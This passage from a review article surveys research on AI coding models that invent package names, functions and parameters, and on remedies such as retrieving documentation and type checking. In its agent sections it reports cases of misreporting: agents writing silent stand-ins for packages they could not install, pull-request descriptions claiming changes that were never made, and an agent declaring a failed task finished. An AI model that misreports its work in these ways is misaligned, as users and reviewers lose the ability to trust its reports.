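| Dracarys | 70 billion | 20.4% | 2.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 24.4% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 11.4% | 5.5% | 28.8% |
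| Granite 3.0 | 8 billion | 24.6% | 46.2% | 42.9% |

Nemotron and Dracarys are both versions of Llama 3.1 70B that other companies trained further. Nemotron's average rate was 1.8%, compared with 22.8% for the original. In both JavaScript and Rust, it invented a package in one of 455 answers. Further training can therefore greatly reduce the rate without changing the model's size, though this result does not show which part of the training was responsible. Nemotron's developer, NVIDIA, employs three of the paper's four authors.

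Djire and colleagues test the effect of size more cleanly by comparing smaller and larger models from the same family. The rate fell from 47.9% for the Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 27.6% for the one with 3 billion. It also fell from 38.2% to 18.4% between two Gemma 3 models, and from 39.2% to 20.9% between two DeepSeek Coder models. The pattern does not always hold for commercial models, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Churilov first attributed this partly to Haiku's use of extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before answering, but withdrew the explanation after finding that neither model had used it.

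A model's score on ordinary coding tests may predict its hallucination rate better than its size does. Krishna and colleagues found a correlation of −0.79 between hallucination rates and scores on HumanEval, but only −0.29 for MBPP, another set of short programming problems. Models built specifically for coding had higher average rates than general ones, but the researchers did not consider the difference meaningful because there were so few models.

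The wording of a request also affects how often models invent packages. When Krishna and colleagues asked for code using a package that does not exist, models invented packages almost twice as often as they did for ordinary tasks. The ratio is approximate because the researchers made fewer of these requests.

### Models with search and other tools

None of the models in these measurements could search the web, consult a registry or try to install a package, and their developers have since released newer models. Coding agents can do all three, so they might catch an invented name before a user sees it, but few studies have measured how often they do.

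*Slopsquatting*, Park's 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro, compared ordinary models with coding agents. Park gave 11 models 100 web programming tasks, then took the ten tasks that had produced the most invented packages and ran them by hand in three agents: Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The agents invented roughly half as many packages as the ordinary models. Cursor, which had added tools for searching the web and current documentation, did best but still invented some names.

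The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Park chose the tasks on which the ordinary models had done worst, and since poor results are partly due to chance, those models would probably have done better on a second attempt too. His count of invented names also appears to include at least one false alarm, `opentelemetry`, which is the import name of a real package, `opentelemetry-api`.

Many of the invented names also came from the requests. Park had a language model write the tasks and told it to ask for the latest libraries, and it seems to have made some of them up. One task requires "the latest VulcanMind inference library", and Claude Code listed `vulcanmind` among the packages to install. In the five examples the report prints, agents named 11 missing packages, and eight of those names came from the request. The results therefore measure whether agents question a false request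 more than how often they invent a package on their own.

In established projects, agents may have few occasions to invent a package name. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that coding agents proposed to popular open-source projects. Of these, 29.5% imported a library, but only 1.3% added a new package to the project's list of requirements. The rest could mostly rely on packages the project already used or on the standard library.

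Twist and Zhang did not check whether the new packages existed. Their data also contain only the changes that agents submitted, so they would not normally include packages that an agent tried and failed to install. Agents also do not necessarily report a problem when an installation fails. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, found that agents unable to install a required package usually wrote a stand-in for it.

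## Invented functions and requests that cannot be met

Code that uses only real packages may still call functions or set parameters that those packages do not have. These inventions are harder to count than invented packages because no single catalogue lists every function, libraries add, rename and remove functions between versions, and a company's own code may not appear in any public list.

### Code for existing projects

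Most functions in popular open-source projects depend on other code, often code in the same project. A model that writes such a function has to use names it may never have seen. The problem is worse with private code, which Gao and colleagues list among the settings where hallucinations are more likely.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, gave six models 230 tasks from real Python projects and collected ten programs per task from each. The models, GPT-3.5 and five smaller ones, are all now old. One project defined the function `generate_default_observer_schema_dict`, but PanGu-α called `generate_default_schema`, which did not exist. In another task, CodeGen wrote `datetime.timedelta(year=1)`, although Python's `timedelta` has no `year` parameter.

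References to things the project had not defined or imported made up 11.3% of the hallucinations. Mistakes about library functions made up 20.4%, but that category includes real functions used wrongly. Both percentages depend on a broad definition of hallucination, in which the largest category is code that does not meet the task's requirements, and they do not measure how many programs contained an invented name.

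In a more recent study, *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and two other models repair 832 real bugs, and found hallucinations in 72.7% of the 812 repairs they examined by hand. This figure has the same problem as the earlier one, because they count a repair as hallucinated if it does not compile, fails the tests or departs from what the developers intended. In almost half of the hallucinated repairs, the model had misjudged the cause of the bug.

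Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, come closer to counting references to missing things. They examined 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent that fixes reported bugs in real Python projects, and found that 9,595 of its 120,801 actions (7.9%) relied on something absent from the agent's environment. These actions occurred in 43.9% of the runs. In one case, the agent tried to import `env` from a module that offered only `Env`.

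Missing files and folders accounted for 43% of these actions. Failed imports accounted for 24%, and missing functions, variables and other names for 17%, or about 1.4% of everything the agents did. The import figure includes real packages that weren't installed on that machine, so it doesn't measure how often the agents invented packages.

Runs that failed to fix the bug were more likely to contain such an action (46.6%) than successful runs (32.3%). Much of that difference arises because failed runs had almost twice as many actions on average. Per action, the rates were 8.2% in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones.

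Shan and colleagues traced 1,606 cases in which an agent's command failed because of a missing file, package or name. In 70% of them, the agent later ran a corrected version, after a median of three further steps and 22,400 tokens. In the other 30%, it never retried the command and went on to fail the task.

### Functions from the wrong version

Some names are real but belong to a different version of the library. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The task was to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 and set how strongly it smooths the data. GPT-4o-mini used the parameter `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

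GitChameleon 2.0 contains 328 such problems from 26 libraries. Each problem specifies a library version, and hidden tests run the model's code with that version installed. The best models in the initial tests, including o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved between 48% and 51% of the problems. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models could have seen them in training. Problems that needed a newly added feature were the hardest, with success rates of 25% to 50%.

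A model can fail a coding problem without hallucinating. Its code may contain an ordinary bug or use a deprecated feature, one that still works but that the library's developers advise against using and may later remove. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* cites an earlier finding that 37.4% of GPT-3.5's API calls were deprecated.

*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) attributes such calls to training text that mixes code for old and new versions. The rate is high partly because the tasks involved deprecated functions, as *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) notes in its research summary.

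In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) separate invented names from outdated ones. They installed 29 versions of three Python libraries (PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy) and recorded the functions and parameters in each. Software can then check whether a name a model writes exists in the requested version, only in another version, or in none. They tested 13 models, mostly without step-by-step reasoning or tools.

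In one task, the model reads a description of a function and has to name it. The table shows the results for PyTorch functions that changed, appeared or disappeared between versions:

| Model | Right function | Another real function | Function from another version | In no recorded version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 8.0% | 0.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.8% | 9.9% | 0.5% | 9.7% |
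| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7% | 7.6% | 0.4% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 50.3% | 15.6% | 0.3% | 33.8% |

Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models err mostly by confusing real functions rather than inventing new ones. In this task, the top three models confused real functions only slightly more often than they invented names, and the other two invented names about two to four times as often as they confused real ones. Inventions were rarer when the models completed real code. Given a description of the function and the library version, GPT-5.5 named a nonexistent function in 3.7% of cases for PyTorch, 1.2% for NumPy and 0.5% for SciPy.

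Outdated parameters were more common than outdated functions. When GPT-5.5 listed all the parameters of PyTorch functions whose parameters had changed, 6.3% of its answers belonged to another version and 6.5% belonged to no version. When it wrote code, the figures were 1.5% and 2.5%, probably because it could leave out optional parameters it was unsure of.

Stating the library version in the prompt made almost no difference. For PyTorch functions that had changed, it raised the accuracy of GPT-5.1 by 1.2 points and Gemini 3 Flash by 1.6, and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.1. With reasoning switched on, the gains were still under three points. The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 of these tasks, but the model never used it. They suggest that a model looks something up only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge, and that it does not notice when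 its knowledge is outdated.

### Why rare and recently changed functions should fail most

The singleton argument is a reason to expect models to often invent the names of rarely used parameters. A recent name change causes a different problem, because the training data may contain many examples of a name that is no longer correct.

Suppose that 1,000 programs in the training data use a certain parameter, and 950 of them date from before it was renamed. Program files seldom specify which version of a library they need, so the model has little basis for telling the two groups apart. A calibrated model would then write the old name about 95% of the time. This works for a project that still uses the old version, but nearly always fails with the new one. Stating the version in the prompt helps only if the model has learned which name goes with which version.

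The results from Cipollone and colleagues fit this explanation. Accuracy on unchanged PyTorch functions stayed about the same from the oldest version to the newest, but accuracy on changed functions fell further behind. The gap grew from 7.5 to 24.8 points for GPT-5.1, and from 5.6 to 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Training that ended before the newest versions came out may explain part of the growing gap, but not all of it. The gap also grows for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose training data extend past the release of every version in the test. Cipollone and colleagues attribute it to how much code for each version had accumulated by the time of training, but they did not measure that amount. The mix of functions also changes with the version, because newly added functions can only appear in tests of later versions.

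Describing a library update in the prompt does not always override what a model has learned. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, gave 11 older models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, short descriptions of 270 real library updates. About 75% of the resulting programs tried to use the updated function, and only 43% of those ran. Incorrect parameters caused 27% of the failures to run.

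### Requests that contain the invention

In the tests so far, each request had a correct answer. But developers sometimes get a name wrong in a request, and a model may then use that name in its code. Twist, Harman and colleagues studied this in *Library Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code* (2025). According to a summary by Dasu and colleagues, misspelled names and requests that refer to a future date can lead models to import libraries that do not exist.

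Dasu and colleagues turned such requests into a benchmark in September 2026. They wrote 270 requests that nobody can fulfil, each with a short note explaining why. Any code that claims to fulfil one must rely on something false, so the researchers do not have to work out whether a failure is a bug or a hallucination. The requests cover six programming languages and fall into three groups:

- **Theoretical impossibilities**, such as counting exactly how many different items appear in an endless stream while using a fixed amount of memory.
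- **Plausible but nonexistent things**, such as the npm package `express-fastrouter` or an invented compiler setting.
- **Typos and other traps**, such as a misspelled package name or a classic problem with a twist that makes the textbook answer wrong.

A model could do well on the impossible requests by refusing everything, so the researchers added 91 solvable controls. Each is an impossible request changed just enough to make it solvable. In one, a real package replaces an invented one.

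Seventeen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each answered all 361 requests once, producing 6,137 responses. The models date from 2023 to 2026 and have between 6.7 billion and 671 billion parameters.

### Judging the responses

Claude Opus 4.6 labelled each response "hallucination", "refusal" or "correct", given the request and the note. A response that warns that a package may not exist but uses it anyway counts as a hallucination. One that corrects a misspelled name and uses the real package counts as correct.

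To check the judge, one of the researchers labelled 138 responses by hand. The judge's verdicts matched 94% of these labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the researcher first labelled the responses without seeing the verdicts, but then reconsidered only the labels that differed from them.

Most of the remaining disagreements concerned controls in which a model had used a real package but invented one of its functions. The reported counts imply that the judge labelled these responses hallucinations while the human label was "correct". An invented function fits the paper's definition of hallucination, so the judge may have been right. If so, the human labels undercount the kind of error most likely in ordinary, solvable tasks.

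### Hallucination and refusal rates

Models hallucinated in 54% of their responses to the impossible requests and refused in 31%. In the other 15%, they gave an acceptable answer without refusing, for example by correcting a typo. The hallucination rate ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B.

Only one of the 1,547 responses to the controls was a wrongful refusal, so the models seem to have room to refuse more often before they become unhelpful. But the researchers do not report separate results for real packages that are new or obscure, where wrongful refusals seem most likely. The models' reluctance to refuse is unsurprising, since common coding benchmarks contain only solvable tasks.

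Larger models did better, though not equally on every kind of request:

| Model size (parameters) | Models | All impossible requests | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent things | npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 77% | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 51% | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 40% | 32% | 61% | 85% |

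One likely reason is that textbooks and articles explain why certain algorithms are impossible, but hardly any text says that a particular package does not exist. An unfamiliar name could belong to an obscure package or to one published after training, and knowing more computer science does not settle whether the package exists.

The evidence on model size has weaknesses. The trend for nonexistent things is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). The researchers ran the 12 smaller models in a compressed form that stores each parameter less precisely, which may have made them worse. A comparison within one model family partly avoids these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion parameters both hallucinated on 46% of the impossible requests. The larger one did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but not on nonexistent things (80% against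 79%).

Size is also a poor predictor of how often an individual model hallucinates. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest, hallucinated on all 22 requests for nonexistent npm and Rust packages, while MiniMax-M3 did so on half of them. MiniMax-M3 reasons at length before answering, and on 28 of the 361 requests, eight of them solvable, it used up its limit of 16,384 tokens without answering. With a limit of 131,072 tokens, it finished 23 of the 28.

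### How wording changes the result

Models caught obvious errors much more often than plausible ones. They hallucinated on only 14% of requests with a misspelled package name, but on 94% of requests for a nonexistent npm package with a plausible name. When asked about one such package, `dotenv-vault-lite`, 16 of the 17 models hallucinated. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an install command, configuration options and a security tip for it.

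The rate for nonexistent PyPI packages was lower, at 63%. But when models chose packages themselves, Churilov found that Python had the higher rate. Accepting a false name from a user and inventing one unprompted therefore seem to be different weaknesses, and a model's score on one may not predict its score on the other.

The researchers also varied how each request was phrased. Requests for an example "for our internal docs" led to hallucinations 64% of the time, compared with 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language and 44% for a "quick question". Mentioning a deadline or a request from a manager gave rates in between. Models may be less likely to flag problems with a task that sounds like approved, routine work.

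The size of this effect is uncertain. Each request appeared in only one phrasing, and only 21 to 32 requests used each phrasing, so some phrasings may have received harder requests. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the internal-documentation phrasing and the two question phrasings runs from 8 to 34 points. Measuring the effect cleanly would require giving the models each request in every phrasing.

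### Code that fails and code that runs under a false claim

In 47% of the hallucinated responses, the code installed, imported or called something that does not exist, so it would fail with an error unless someone had registered the name. Another 43% were the false claims about working code described earlier. The rest had invalid syntax or contained no code.

This split depends heavily on the mix of requests, so a benchmark with fewer theoretical impossibilities would show far fewer false claims about working code. Among hallucinations about theoretical impossibilities, 80% were such claims, because a model can write an ordinary algorithm and say it meets an impossible requirement. Among hallucinations about nonexistent things, 77% would fail and 18% would run. In the cases that would run, the model had typically written normal code with real packages and attached the fictional name to it.

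About two-thirds of the hallucinations came without any warning, and 19% came with a caveat that the model did not act on. These shares are less certain than the main results, because the judge's classifications of model behaviour matched the human labels in only 67% of cases. Caveats accompanied 29% of hallucinations from the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, compared with 4% from the two with the highest. Dasu and colleagues suggest that tools could hold back code when the model's output expresses doubt.

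### From planted names to everyday use

The 54% rate applies only to requests that are impossible from the start, and the benchmark does not measure how often developers make such requests. In most of them, the user supplies the false name or claim, so the results mainly show whether models challenge a mistake. The solvable controls give a better idea of ordinary work, and the hallucination rate on them was 5%. Even MiniMax-M3 invented two Java standard library methods in response to one of these controls.

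The benchmark also leaves out closed models, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic offer through paid services, and gives the models it tests no tools. A coding agent that tries to install `express-fastrouter` would normally get an error if nobody has registered the name. No such error would expose a false claim about code that runs.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 sets of changes that five coding agents proposed to real projects. They identified 406 (1.7%) whose descriptions seriously disagreed with the code, most often by claiming a change that the agent had not made. Project maintainers accepted 28% of these proposals, compared with 80% of the others.

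## Retrieving documentation before the model writes

Retrieval gives a language model documentation before it writes code, so that it can copy a name instead of recalling it. Spracklen and colleagues found that the benefit for package names differed widely between two models. Other researchers have tested retrieval on functions and parameters, where the results depend heavily on whether the model receives the right page.

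### One function through the pipeline

Microsoft's Azure cloud service has a Python function, `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`, that reports the progress of an upgrade to a deployed application. It appears at most ten times in The Stack v2, a very large public collection of code. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) gave the small model CodeGemma 7B a program that stopped just before this call, with a request for the latest upgrade details in a comment. The model called `get_latest_upgrade_details`, which does not exist.

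A retrieval system would handle the same task in five steps:

1. Software splits the documentation into passages, here one for each function, and stores them in an index.
2. It forms a query. This could be the comment, but Jain and colleagues use the model's first attempt, `get_latest_upgrade_details`.
3. It ranks the passages by their similarity to the query. Jain and colleagues use BM25, a formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. Other systems compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for texts with similar meanings.
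4. It inserts the best passage, or the best few, into the model's input.
5. The model writes the call again.

A shortened version of the inserted passage could look like this:

```
API name: get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress
Client name: ServiceFabricClientAPIs
Required arguments: deployment_name
Optional arguments: timeout
```

From this, the model can copy the right name and see that it has to supply only the name of the deployment.

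Retrieval can fail at several points. If the index comes from a different release of the library, the passage may list a parameter that the installed version lacks. The ranking may put the wrong page first because the invented name shares the words "get" and "upgrade" with real functions, such as `get_cluster_upgrade_progress`. Even with the right page in its input, the model may write a call from memory. The page itself may be misleading, as with the Ember documentation, whose module names look like npm packages that nobody has registered.

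### A first draft as the query

Searching with a draft works because an invented name often resembles the real one. *De-Hallucinator* (Eghbali and Pradel, 2024) applies this idea to functions defined in the user's own project, which a model may never have seen. In the paper's worked example, a model that has to sort documents by their relevance to a keyword sorts them by `x.score`, which does not exist.

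A search based on the unfinished code finds only `find_by_keyword`, a function the code already uses. When the search is based on the draft, it finds `relevance`, the project's own function for scoring a document against a keyword. The tool adds the definition of `relevance` to the input, and the model then completes the line correctly. If the second draft is still wrong, the tool can search again using that draft, though most of the benefit comes from the first round.

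Eghbali and Pradel tested the method on 440 tasks from 11 Python projects, using four models that are now old. Without the method, between 4.8% and 8.3% of function calls exactly matched the original code, depending on the model. With it, between 5.9% and 13.4% did. These rates are low partly because the researchers left out tasks that a model had already completed perfectly. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, which counted the best of the tool's several attempts.

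Finding the right definition was the main difficulty. In a manual check of 20 tasks per model, the model's input included the correct definition for only two to six of the 22 to 25 function uses. Retrieval usually failed because the first draft had too little in common with the correct code. Searching with a draft therefore works well when the model has roughly the right idea but the wrong name, and poorly when it has misunderstood the task. It also makes the user wait for the model to write the code twice.

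### Rare and common functions

Jain and colleagues built CloudAPIBench to test whether documentation helps more with rare functions than common ones. It has 622 short Python tasks, each needing one call to AWS or Azure. They classed a function as rare if its name appeared at most ten times in the relevant files of The Stack v2, and as common if it appeared more than 100 times. They counted a call as valid if it used a suitable function and its arguments fitted that function's definition. They did not run the calls, so a valid call could still pass a wrong value.

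Without documentation, GPT-4o wrote valid calls for 93.66% of common functions but only 38.58% of rare ones. StarCoder2 15B, whose training data included The Stack v2, dropped from 88.78% to 24.72%. These results are consistent with the singleton argument, under which models should invent more where the training data contain fewer examples. They are not a direct test of it, because the rare group mixes functions seen once with functions seen ten times or never. Also, not all invalid calls are inventions. About half of GPT-4o's invalid calls to rare functions named something that does not exist, and most of the others called the right function with the wrong arguments.

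The researchers tested the effect of a weak retriever by setting theirs to return a single page, which was the right one only half the time. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's calls that were valid. In the last column, the system retrieved a page only when the first draft looked doubtful.

| Functions | No documentation | Always retrieve | Retrieve when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 93.66% | 54.63% | 94.15% |
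| In between | 78.67% | 53.33% | 82.00% |
| Rare | 38.58% | 47.94% | 55.43% |
| All | 66.40% | 51.45% | 74.60% |

Always retrieving a page raised GPT-4o's success rate for rare functions by 9.36 points but lowered it for common ones by 39.02. The rate was then close to 50% for every group, about the same as the share of retrieved pages that described the right function. This suggests that the model mostly used whatever function the page described, even when it would have used the right one without the page.

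The other models lost less on common functions, between 18 and 26 points among the largest of each family. The size of the loss also depends on the artificial retriever. In separate tests on StarCoder2 3B, documentation stopped doing harm on common functions once the retriever returned the right page more than 80% of the time. Supplying two or more pages instead of one also recovered some of the loss.

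### Retrieving only when in doubt

The selective method retrieves documentation if the function name in the draft is missing from the index of real functions, as `get_latest_upgrade_details` would be, or if the model's confidence in the name is below 0.8. Otherwise it keeps the draft. Jain and colleagues measure confidence as the lowest probability that the model gave to any token in the name. If a name consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.41, the confidence is 0.41.

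Both checks are useful because a model can choose a real function that does the wrong job, which the index check misses but the confidence check can sometimes catch. In tests on StarCoder2 3B, using the index check alone preserved performance on common functions, but the model produced valid calls for only 36% of rare ones, compared with 46% when the system always retrieved documentation. The confidence check looks only at the function's name, because a model may reasonably be unsure which of several good values to give an argument.

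With both checks, GPT-4o's overall rate was 8.20 points higher than without documentation. The system retrieved a page for 51% of rare functions and 3% of common ones. The system improved the overall rate for the largest model in each of the five families, though DeepSeek Coder 33B still lost 3.4 points on common functions.

This method would miss some errors caused by library updates. A model's confidence may be high for an old name that appeared often in its training data. The lookup catches an old function name if the index matches the installed version, but neither the lookup nor the confidence check examines parameters. A draft that used Seaborn's outdated `bw` parameter would therefore pass if the model's confidence in the function's name was high.

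### Which parts of a page help

Inserting a whole page is expensive, and much of it may be irrelevant. Jain and colleagues compared shorter versions by giving StarCoder2 3B the right page every time and varying how much of it they included:

| Information supplied | Average added tokens | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.80% |
| Function name | 36 | 52.73% |
| Name and description | 79 | 53.22% |
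| Name and list of arguments | 53 | 86.82% |
| Full documentation | 685 | 88.75% |

The list of arguments accounted for most of the benefit. Adding the rest of the page improved the result by less than two points and used about 13 times as many tokens.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, seem to find the opposite. They tested GPT-4o-mini and three open models on 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries (Polars, Ibis, GeoPandas and Ivy). Each task gave the model a few lines of code and the expected output, and the model had to supply the missing function call. The researchers then ran the completed code to check that its output matched.

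Adding the five best-ranked pages to the input raised average success rates by 83% to 220%, depending on the library. For Ibis, the average rose from 19% without documentation to 57% with the five pages and 74% with only the right page. Documentation also helped with pandas, a far more popular library, where the corresponding averages were 56%, 80% and 91%.

Example code was the most useful part of these pages. Removing it cut the success rate of the best model tested, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, from 66–82% to 22–39%. Part of the drop came from worse retrieval, because the software had been matching the code in the task to the code in the examples. Removing descriptions made little difference, and removing parameter lists slightly improved the results.

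The tasks largely explain the disagreement with Jain and colleagues. Chen and colleagues made each task from the example in the function's own documentation, so the page usually contained the exact answer. They then tested 133 Ivy functions whose pages showed a different use from the one in the task, always supplying the right page:

| Model | No page | Full page | Page without its example |
|---|---|---|---|
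| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 55.6% | 83.5% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.6% | 78.9% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6% | 69.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 44.4% | 66.2% | 78.2% |

Documentation still helped a great deal, so models can benefit from it even when they can't copy the answer. But all four models did better without the mismatched example, because they tended to copy details that did not fit the task. In one case, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B copied the setting `'VALID'` from an example when the task needed `'SAME'`. It got the call right after the researchers added four examples that used both settings. A fifth model, which reasons before answering, did slightly better with the mismatched examples than without them.

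Pages about similar functions can also mislead a model. For a task that needed Polars' `starts_with`, the software retrieved the pages for both `starts_with` and `ends_with`, and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B used `ends_with`. It succeeded when given only the `starts_with` page. Such mistakes caused most of the failures in which the right page was among the five retrieved.

Irrelevant pages did much less damage here than in CloudAPIBench. For two of the models, the five retrieved pages turned success into failure on only about 4% of tasks. The retriever was better, placing the right page among the top five for 72% to 94% of tasks, and the models knew less about these libraries. When the researchers replaced the unfinished code with a plain English description, the right Polars page was among the top five for only 31% of tasks, but documentation still raised the average success rate from 21% to 43%.

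### Outdated pages and ignored pages

A documentation page can describe the right function and still be wrong for the installed version of the library. In the three libraries that Cipollone and colleagues tracked, between 33% and 71% of the recorded names changed, appeared or disappeared across the versions studied. According to *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026), an earlier benchmark, LibEvolutionEval, showed that version-specific documentation can improve code completion. But that benchmark scored code by its text, so its results do not show whether the completed programs would have run.

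Outdated project documents can cause similar errors. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a coding agent that followed an old specification for a game's combat system. The specification referred to data fields that the project had since replaced, so the agent calculated damage in a way the developers had abandoned. The code looked correct, and the problem appeared only in testing.

Ashik and colleagues tested whether models follow correct documentation by putting it directly into the input for their 270 library updates, so that no search could fail. Full documentation raised the share of programs that tried to use the updated function from 75% to 93%. Among those programs, the share that ran rose from 43% to 66%. Documentation therefore prevented most cases of models ignoring an update, but a much smaller share of the errors they made when using the updated function.

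Functions whose name, parameters or return value had changed were the hardest. Only 58% of the programs in which models tried to use them ran successfully. One likely reason is that the new call looks so much like the old one that models write the old one instead. For CodeLlama 13B, full documentation even lowered this rate from 42% to 14%. The rate rose to 64% when the model was prompted to reason about the documentation first and then check its finished code against it.

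Across all 11 models, having the model reason first raised the share of programs that ran by about two percentage points, and the final check raised it by another nine. Even then, 976 of the 2,970 programs failed: 195 did not use the update, and 781 used it but did not run. All the models had training data that ended before December 2023, and GPT-4o-mini did best, so newer models may follow documentation more reliably.

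Chen and colleagues saw a similar error when they gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite the correct documentation page for Polars' `rolling_quantile`. The model added `min_periods=1`, which made the call fail. The better-known pandas library has a parameter with that name for similar calculations, so the model may have confused the two libraries.

### Agents that look things up

Coding agents can search for documentation and learn from error messages as they work, but giving them documentation can still help. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) found this when it tested nine models on 224 office tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The agents wrote code that sent requests to these services, and they had no documentation, documentation for the relevant service, or documentation for all four.

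Giving the agents the relevant documentation raised the share of tasks they completed without mistakes by 7.0 percentage points. It helped most with Box's Hub functions, which the company released in July 2025, after most of the models' training data ended. On a score that gives partial credit, the agents gained 19.0 points on tasks that used these functions and 3.4 points on other Box tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Devstral gained about 31 points on the new functions and nothing on the familiar ones.

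In one Hub task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to collect a set of research files. Without documentation, it tried an older Box feature called Collections, got empty replies, and reported that it had finished. It used the right functions and completed the task when it had the documentation. Across all tasks, the share of runs with a hallucination fell by 21.2 percentage points when agents had the relevant documentation, according to a language model that classified the errors.

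Giving the agents documentation for all four services raised the completion rate almost as much, by 6.8 points, but the average partial-credit score hardly changed. For Linear, that score fell by 4.0 points, which Pysklo and colleagues attribute to irrelevant text competing for the model's attention. They put the documentation into the agents' input themselves, so their results do not show whether the agents would have looked for it.

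Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a system that searches for documentation itself. Their 300 tasks use LangChain and four other fast-changing Python libraries for building AI applications. A model first lists the libraries a task needs. Software then searches the web for their official documentation and extracts import lines and short examples. After the model writes the program, the system compiles it, installs missing packages and compares the code with the documentation. If it finds a problem, the model tries again.

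Compared with asking the model directly, the system reduced library errors by 38.1% for GPT-5 and by up to 54.6% for the other four models. The share of programs that compiled and met the researchers' requirements for library use rose by 4 percentage points for GPT-5 and 16 for Llama 3. The researchers counted these programs as correct without requiring them to pass tests of what they do.

These gains come from searching, checking and repeated attempts together. Majdoub and colleagues removed each component in turn and report that all of them contributed. Current documentation may help because many library errors are outdated references rather than inventions. In an earlier sample of 100 programs written by models including Mistral and DeepSeek, the researchers found 93 imports of a real item from the wrong place and 28 of something that did not exist.

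An agent can avoid outdated pages by reading the source code of the installed library, which always matches the version that will run. Separate documentation may then add little. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), a small model, Flash-lite, worked on code with and without a written description. The description helped when it explained a requirement that the visible code did not show, but made no difference when it only restated that code, even for a real file of 423 lines. Source code is less helpful for libraries that create their functions as they run. Amazon's `boto3`, for example, builds its functions from separate data files, so an agent has to read those files or list the functions while the library is running.

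An agent with access to documentation may not use it. In tests by Cipollone and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a search tool but never used it. Jain's selective method avoids this problem because software decides when to retrieve.

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 557 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents. The agents opened, searched or edited documents 3,033 times, but only 1.3% of these actions involved descriptions of a library's or program's functions. About 60% involved instruction files written for agents or the agents' own notes. Only 7.5% of all the actions followed a failure. The records do not cover web pages or the explanations inside source code, so the agents may have consulted more documentation than these figures show.

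Only 16 of the 3,033 actions were calls to a dedicated documentation tool. Some companies offer documentation servers, which send current library documentation to an agent on request, and promote them as a way to prevent outdated or invented function calls. The results from Pysklo and colleagues make some benefit plausible for functions released after a model's training. But their agents received the right documentation without asking for it, whereas a server helps only if the agent calls it and gets the right page for the installed version. None of these researchers gave agents the same tasks with and without a server, which would be necessary to test the companies' claims.

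## Type checkers and constrained generation

A model can have the right documentation in its input and still write an incorrect call from memory. A type checker can find such errors afterwards by comparing the code with the library's declared interface. Constrained decoding uses similar information during generation to stop the model from writing an invalid name.

### How a type checker resolves a call

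A value's type, such as number, text or table, determines which functions a program can call on it. Type checkers read a library's types from its source code or from stubs, which are files that list functions, parameters and types without the working code. For the password example, a checker can take these steps:

1. The import line shows that `pd` stands for pandas.
2. The pandas interface includes `read_csv`, but none of that function's parameters has the name `skip_blank`, so the checker reports an error.
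3. The interface gives the type that `read_csv` returns, a DataFrame (a pandas table), so `users` is a DataFrame.
4. A DataFrame has no `remove_nulls` function, so the checker reports another error.

*Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same procedure to Java code for Android phones. In its example, a model updating an old audio setting calls `setStreamType` on an object that assembles the new settings. A function with that name exists, but it belongs to a different type of object, so searching for the name would not reveal the mistake. The tool follows a chain of calls from left to right and uses the return type of each call to check the next.

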